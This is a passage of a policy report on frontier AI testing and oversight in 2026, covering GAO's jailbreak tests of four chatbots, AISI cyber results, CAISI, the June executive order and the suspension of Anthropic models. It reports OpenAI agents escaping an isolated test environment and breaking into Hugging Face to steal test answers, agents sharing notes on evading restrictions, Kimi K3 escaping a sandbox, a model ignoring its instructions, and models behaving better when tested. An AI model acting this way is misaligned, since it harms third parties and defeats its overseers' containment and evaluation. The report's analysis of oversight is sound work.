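The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested products already available to the public. In spring 2026 its investigators opened accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards activated on all four, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, as MeriTalk reported when GAO released its findings on 18 November.

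GAO consulted experts and judged the plans "largely viable". But one attack date matched no scheduled event and some maps were wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The investigators also contributed outside sources and their own experience to the plans. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'.

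Anthropic made the more fundamental objection that GAO had not measured how far somebody could get without a chatbot, and so could not say how much danger the chatbots added. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the products.

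The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a determined user could get past the safeguards of all four. One company noted that about a third of the replies GAO had asked about were harmless, another third were refusals, and others steered the user towards something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that investigators still got the information they wanted, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Walsh's reply is more convincing. A high refusal rate is reassuring about casual misuse, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only a few useful answers.

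When the report became public, the tests were at least five months old. All four companies said they had since improved their products. OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses, reran them on GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, though GAO did not check this. The companies' replies suggest that testing after release can still prompt fixes, but by then customers, including any malicious ones, have been using the weaker version for months.

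### What a power to refuse approval would change

AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The same is true of capability tests in general. Mythos Preview was still making progress in April when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and a criminal group or a foreign government might spend more. An authority with approval powers could reduce this problem somewhat by requiring the developer to pay for longer tests and supply its best supporting software. But even longer tests could not prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the authority would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, because it could not approve any model if it demanded certainty.

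Tests also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's ranges lasted accordingly:

| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
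|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
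| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Once every new model can solve a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. Approval powers would not fix this and could make it worse. AISI can replace a test whenever it likes, but a regulator that writes a particular test into its rules may need months of consultation to change it, and developers would have good reason to resist a harder one. It would be better for the law to set the safety standard and let the regulator choose the tests.

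Rapid progress also limits how much time a refusal can gain. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this gap might not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A refusal that covered only closed models would then delay the spread of the ability by months, which is still valuable if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

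The middle rows of the table show another weakness. The newer version of Mythos Preview arrived only a month after the first and solved a range that the first had failed to solve, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Both versions had the same name, and a tester who had examined only the first would have had an out-of-date picture of what Anthropic's partners could soon be using. Legal powers address this limit best, through a rule like the one Byrne's committee proposed, which would require a new assessment after any material change. But "material" is hard to define, because developers alter models and filters constantly and nobody can tell from the size of an alteration how much it will affect behaviour. If every update needed full approval, urgent safety repairs would be delayed too.

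It is also hard to judge the risk of a product in use from a laboratory result. In comments quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI noted that a real attacker who wanted to repeat the Zero Energy result would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into a network and stay ahead of its security team. However, a real attacker would have internet access, which AISI cut off for the Zero Energy runs. That was a sensible precaution after July, but it made the test less realistic.

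An authority with approval powers could require safeguard tests on the finished product and allow a limited release first, so that it could study real use before deciding on a wider one. This would narrow the gap between laboratory tests and public use but not close it, because a few vetted partners behave differently from millions of customers. Testing products already on sale, as GAO did, supplies some of the missing evidence and requires no approval power. To act on what such tests reveal, however, an authority needs the power to recall products.

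A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in actual use, and a legal power to refuse approval cannot prevent that.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 9 July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion a week later without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that they were its own, according to Fortune (2026). Approval before release does not cover this stage of development.

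The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced safeguards so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI ran them in an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install programs, exploited it to escape the environment, and worked out that Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, might hold the answers. They then stole the answers from its production database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

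The intruders reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its service credentials, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

Earlier signs had appeared in May, when OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that should have been impossible within the test environment, and the agents began leaving one another notes about ways round the restrictions. OpenAI executives did not explain this publicly until August. In June, no outside authority was in a position to ask whether the company's containment was good enough for its July test.

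OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so it would never have applied for approval. A law could cover such cases only by regulating what developers do with models internally, for example by setting containment standards for dangerous tests or requiring a licence to run them. That would be much more intrusive than controlling sales, because inspectors would have to follow research as it happens.

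More testing can increase this risk. To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers remove the protections that would restrain it in public use. OpenAI's product guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but OpenAI had left them off for the test. AISI made a similar mistake the same month, despite its strong safety record and lack of commercial motive. An approval regime that required such tests of every frontier model would need containment rules for testers as well as developers.

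## The US testing centre from 2023 to 2026

The United States has most of the leading AI developers but a much smaller testing body than Britain. That body, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Like AISI, CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release.

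### A mandate without a statute

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. In 2024 the institute drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks, and ran a joint test with its British counterpart, according to NIST.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In May 2025 officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). By 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced a different name without the word "Safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise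 of national security". A week earlier he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The examples did not include loss of human control over AI, which AISI studies. CAISI was also to compare American models with foreign ones and look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models. The U.S. Department of Commerce said CAISI would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task is in tension with testing, because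 a finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks are worded almost exactly as they were in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

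Congress has never written these responsibilities into law, and nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A president can therefore rename, redirect or close it without a vote. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The centre would then be harder to dismantle but would still have no power over releases.

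### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them to reflect its priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI was missing from the British minister's list of companies that had recently given AISI pre-deployment access.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a task force CAISI runs. The agreements also allow classified testing, which matters for weapons questions whose answers are secret.

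The announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no duty to repair a fault and no promise to delay a release. NIST said only that the agreements would drive "voluntary product improvements".

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small office. Some were of advanced models that developers had not yet released. NIST did not list the models or say what the developers changed afterwards, so the total does not show how often CAISI found or prevented a serious danger.

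iTnews reported in June that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. The text survives because NIST had also emailed the announcement to subscribers. The deletion did not necessarily end the agreements, and CAISI continued testing.

### Public tests of Chinese models

CAISI's public reports in 2025 and 2026 dealt mainly with Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without the developer's cooperation.

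One was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI tested a set of models on the same kinds of tasks and scored them on a common scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The four-month gap in cyber ability is consistent with AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in that area.

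CAISI also attacked the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models. It also seemed to resist hijacking better, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. But these results are weak reassurance, because people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, as NIST (2026) pointed out.

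In July CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They gave it a foothold in The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network that AISI had used on Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 took over the network in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. The agencies also tested models on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Leading American models achieved full exploits in 20, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

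Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but did not plan to publish the weights until later that month, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agencies were therefore able to report the danger before publication, which nobody could reverse. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and an American approval law could not have kept them off the internet. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China.

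### Money and directors

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. On that basis, AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI. AISI also has more than three times the staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from two House members, would authorise $100 million.

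The difference in resources may show in the results. Transformer compared the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI but none to CAISI. The comparison could understate CAISI's findings, since developers would not publish classified ones. CAISI had also found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent the year before, which shows that its staff can do this work.

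CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was completing the formalities of joining.

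Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months in the job. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took charge of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November CAISI still did not have one.

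If the White House did remove Burns over a past employer, other candidates may hesitate to take the job. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at one of the few companies that build them, and they could lose the job whenever the president falls out with that company.

### The order to stop publishing

In early June 2026, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models by security agencies. CAISI would continue to test models and share results inside government. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that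 CAISI was already doing.

Some work still appeared during the pause, including the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. In October Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, published a set of chemistry tests from a partnership with CAISI. The tests should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

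Even the reports on Chinese models became less complete. Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish its findings "as appropriate". In August, Khanna complained that CAISI had dropped such findings from its latest reports, and asked Lutnick to explain the omission, the blocked reports and the deleted agreements.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already objected to the pause. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency but argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American developers. Businesses had also been able to use CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to avoid unsafe models.

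Officials were particularly worried about models like Mythos, and the details of a successful attack are worth keeping secret. But CAISI could still have published reports like AISI's on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, which gave success rates, costs and the limits of the tests without explaining how to carry out an attack.

### Reporting to the White House

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told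 the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass a favoured company, or emphasise those about a company it dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. Toh thinks this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

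Others think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It had lacked influence. Earlier in 2026, when the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models and delayed one of OpenAI's, CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restriction, but competing presidential advisers and business leaders largely determined the outcome. Officials who work alongside those advisers are more likely to get test results to them before they decide.

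CAISI may well gain influence while losing independence. The critics have the stronger case so far, because the White House had already stopped the centre's reports and reportedly removed its director. An informal reporting line also leaves outsiders with no record of who asked for a finding to be changed. Influence that depends on particular officials is also unlikely to last. The White House replaced Cairncross in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, about a month after the plan for CAISI staff to report to him became public.

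### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can act on CAISI's findings only if they hear about them. If CAISI finds that an American model is easy to hijack and tells only the developer and a few officials, a hospital choosing an agent to handle its records won't know to avoid that model, and companies it could be used to attack won't know to strengthen their defences. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers share crash-test data with the public.

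A published report can influence a developer even if it comes out after the release, because a company that expects customers to read about a fault has a reason to fix it before launch. Keeping the report secret removes that reason.

The invented figures from the start of this report illustrate how much less effective voluntary testing might be without publication. In those figures, the chance that a developer acts on a warning is 0.6. Suppose that private warnings alone persuade 0.4 of developers and the prospect of publication persuades a third of the rest, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.6. Without publication, voluntary testing would stop 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 of unsafe releases, down from 0.24.

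Secrecy might make up for some of this loss if developers were more willing to share models with a discreet tester. But even if they gave CAISI every model, the figure would rise only to 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It would return to 0.24 only if the tests also detected 60% of dangers instead of 50%, perhaps because companies disclosed more. That is possible, but nobody outside government can check whether it has happened while the results stay secret.

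Because the centre publishes reports only on Chinese models, buyers can read about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but have no equivalent account of the American products they are more likely to use. The July reports compared the Chinese models with American ones, mainly to show how far ahead the American models were. A buyer could easily conclude that the American models are safer, but the exploit tests showed only that they are better at hacking.

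Companies have begun to invite private evaluators to examine their models, and some of that work will reach the public. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these evaluators' access or do without them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own examiners. One answer is that a government body can publish an unwelcome result without risking the loss of a client, provided the government allows it to publish.

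## The US executive order of June 2026 and its voluntary review

In the spring of 2026, some Trump administration officials wanted the government to vet every new frontier model before release, perhaps with the power to approve it. Instead, the president signed an order on 2 June for a voluntary review led by national security agencies.

### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April had alarmed the White House. By early May officials were weighing several ways to vet models, including a formal government review, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some preferred a system that gave the government first access to new models but no power to block them. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, director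 of the National Economic Council, said the administration might allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

Later that week, on 8 May, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft order would not require government approval. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that, between the previous evening and that morning, Trump spoke to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser until March. Trump then called off the signing. He said that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

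Accounts differ on whether any draft was mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned version that would have compelled companies to take part. But the draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, was voluntary and disclaimed licensing in the same words as the final order. Both accounts could be right if officials dropped a mandatory version before Bloomberg's report. Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review would later become mandatory.

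Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed twelve days later, is nearly identical to that draft. The main change is that the government gets up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others pushed to make it mandatory.

### The terms of the review

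Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for the review. Trump gave three agencies 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order does not mention CAISI.

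The agencies first had to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the threshold or its own model's result.

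The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model they are building counts as covered. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order's wording sets an earlier deadline for access than public release, because developers often give a model to selected partners well before the public gets it, if the public ever does. Many news reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), describe the order as requesting access before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners, so a review tied to public release might never have started. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would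 still be within the terms.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Sacks said on the day of the signing that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That overstates the clause, which only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for such a system. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and in June the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

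### A hypothetical model goes through the review

Suppose an American company has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks and can also help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has several chances to decline the review, and nothing in the order obliges it to act on the results:

| Stage | What the government can do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Run the classified benchmark; the NSA's director decides whether the model is covered | Not ask, and carry on |
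| Access | Test the model for up to 30 days | Refuse, or offer less time |
| Choice of partners | Propose or oppose particular recipients | Choose without the government |
| Bad result | Warn the company and ask it to wait | Repair the model, delay it or release it unchanged |

The benchmark would probably detect the model's hacking skill, but it would not measure the model's ability to help with biological weapons, because it covers only cyber abilities. If the same model were poor at hacking, it would never become a covered model, however much it could help with a pathogen.

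The last row of the table is an inference, since the order contains no procedure for a bad result. The omission was deliberate. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the day before the planned May signing that the order would postpone the decision on what to do if the vetting found a model dangerous.

Other parts of the order suggest why officials wanted early access. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A high score on the benchmark could therefore lead officials to give more defenders access to a model.

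This is a sensible use of a test that can't block a release. If the government learns that a new model can break a widely used operating system, it can help get the flaw repaired before attackers have the model. But thirty days may be too short to repair a lot of old software, and software patches don't protect people against a new pathogen or correct an agent that ignores its instructions, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July tests.

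### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

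Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and neither of those terms has a clear definition. Reviewers, who include officials from several agencies, must keep the models in high-security storage and log who uses them. The government encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which reduces the risk of testing one version and releasing another but leaves less time to correct any problems the reviewers find.

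The framework excludes open models. An American company could therefore publish the weights of a dangerous model without even the voluntary review, and nobody could withdraw them afterwards. The omission may matter less while the best closed models remain several months ahead, because testing them gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but it would matter a great deal if an open model took the lead.

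Even companies inside the process had trouble finding out what the rules were. *Scoop* (2026), a second Axios article, reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document at the August meeting, so participants were relying largely on memory. A month later, sources still did not know how a developer should approach the government or who would examine its model. One said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know one when they were making it.

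The same article reported that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about harm a model causes before release, such as the Hugging Face breach. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

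The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore have no official account of how many models have gone through it or what any company did with the results.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should adopt:

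- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, and applies during training as well as after release. It also calls for companies to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach. But it gives the government no access to models. Trump called the document "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that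 the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who selects the auditors and what standards they apply.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

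These dates will show whether the companies have hired auditors, but not whether the audits are any good. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor and can keep the findings private is under little pressure to pick a demanding one.

### Weak rules and informal pressure

Critics who want stronger oversight object that companies can ignore the June order. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* notes that the order falls far short of the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations of advanced models. Some of Trump's supporters had also wanted a stronger order. Before he signed it, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged him to approve the May draft and called for closer government oversight.

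OpenAI welcomed the order as a step forward but asked the same day for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. In *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, The Decoder suspects that OpenAI has a commercial motive as well as a genuine concern, because compulsory reviews would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

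Other critics think the review is voluntary in name only. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the administration may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. Companies had withheld models and later released them, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato analyst Juan Londoño also warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

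The two complaints are compatible. A company that releases a model against the government's advice does not violate the order, but it may still fear what officials could do under some other law. That fear might stop a dangerous release, or a safe one from a company the president dislikes. The order would be little help to that company in court, since section 5 states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

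The events of June and July are better evidence of White House pressure than of a flaw in the framework, which officials had not yet finished. But the order makes such pressure easier to apply, because it brings officials into contact with a developer before release, when a request to wait is hardest to refuse, and sets no published standard for judging that request.

### The NSA as judge of its own test

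The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The article proposes that research centres with long-term government funding, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

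These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), and the NSA is part of that department. They would be well placed to find technical errors but less independent in a dispute with the NSA.

Görgen's deeper objection is to the choice of the NSA as reviewer. The FDA consults the public on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies classify their work by default. Görgen adds that a secret NSA examination does not amount to a safety review, because the agency's job is to protect the United States, not the model's users elsewhere. The NSA may well be the best judge of whether a model can break into a foreign government's network, but it is a much less obvious choice for judging whether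 a chatbot is safe for the public, a task the order does not give it.

Other critics worry about the narrow focus on cyber risk. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, judging by the leaks, the framework does not address many of the core concerns about AI safety. CAISI's separate agreements still allow tests for biological and chemical dangers, but those tests have no equivalent designation or review period.

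### Speed, secrecy and China

Supporters of the order can point out that it took effect quickly. Officials finished the framework within two months, while Congress might have needed years to create an approval system. A test limited to cyber ability is also easier to build in 60 days than one that covers every danger. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the "voluntary and phased approach" for prioritizing software repairs and the protection of critical infrastructure.

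The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong, because developers could train their models on published test questions and attackers could learn which techniques worry the government most. The case is weaker for the rest of the framework, since companies could know which models qualify, how long a review takes and who sees the results without learning any test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, much as export rules use public measures of a chip's performance. The White House official quoted by Axios said only that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified, and did not claim that publication would be dangerous.

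Sacks's main argument was about China. In May he predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within six months, and argued that the government should therefore strengthen American systems instead of constraining American companies. The July tests of Kimi K3 partly supported his prediction, although the model was still well behind leading American ones at exploiting software flaws.

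A rough calculation shows why the length of the review mattered to him. AISI estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a review delayed each release by its full length, 90 days would use up about two-fifths to three-quarters of that lead, and 30 days about a seventh to a quarter.

The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a developer can run its own safety tests and prepare for launch while the government has the model. The same argument also supports early government access. If rivals will have these abilities within months, a month's warning is more useful to the people who have to repair the software.

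## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after release

Ten days after President Trump signed the order for a voluntary review, his administration forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. No statute gave it the power to approve or refuse AI models, so it used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. This was the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

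Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same trained model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the hacking classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

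| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
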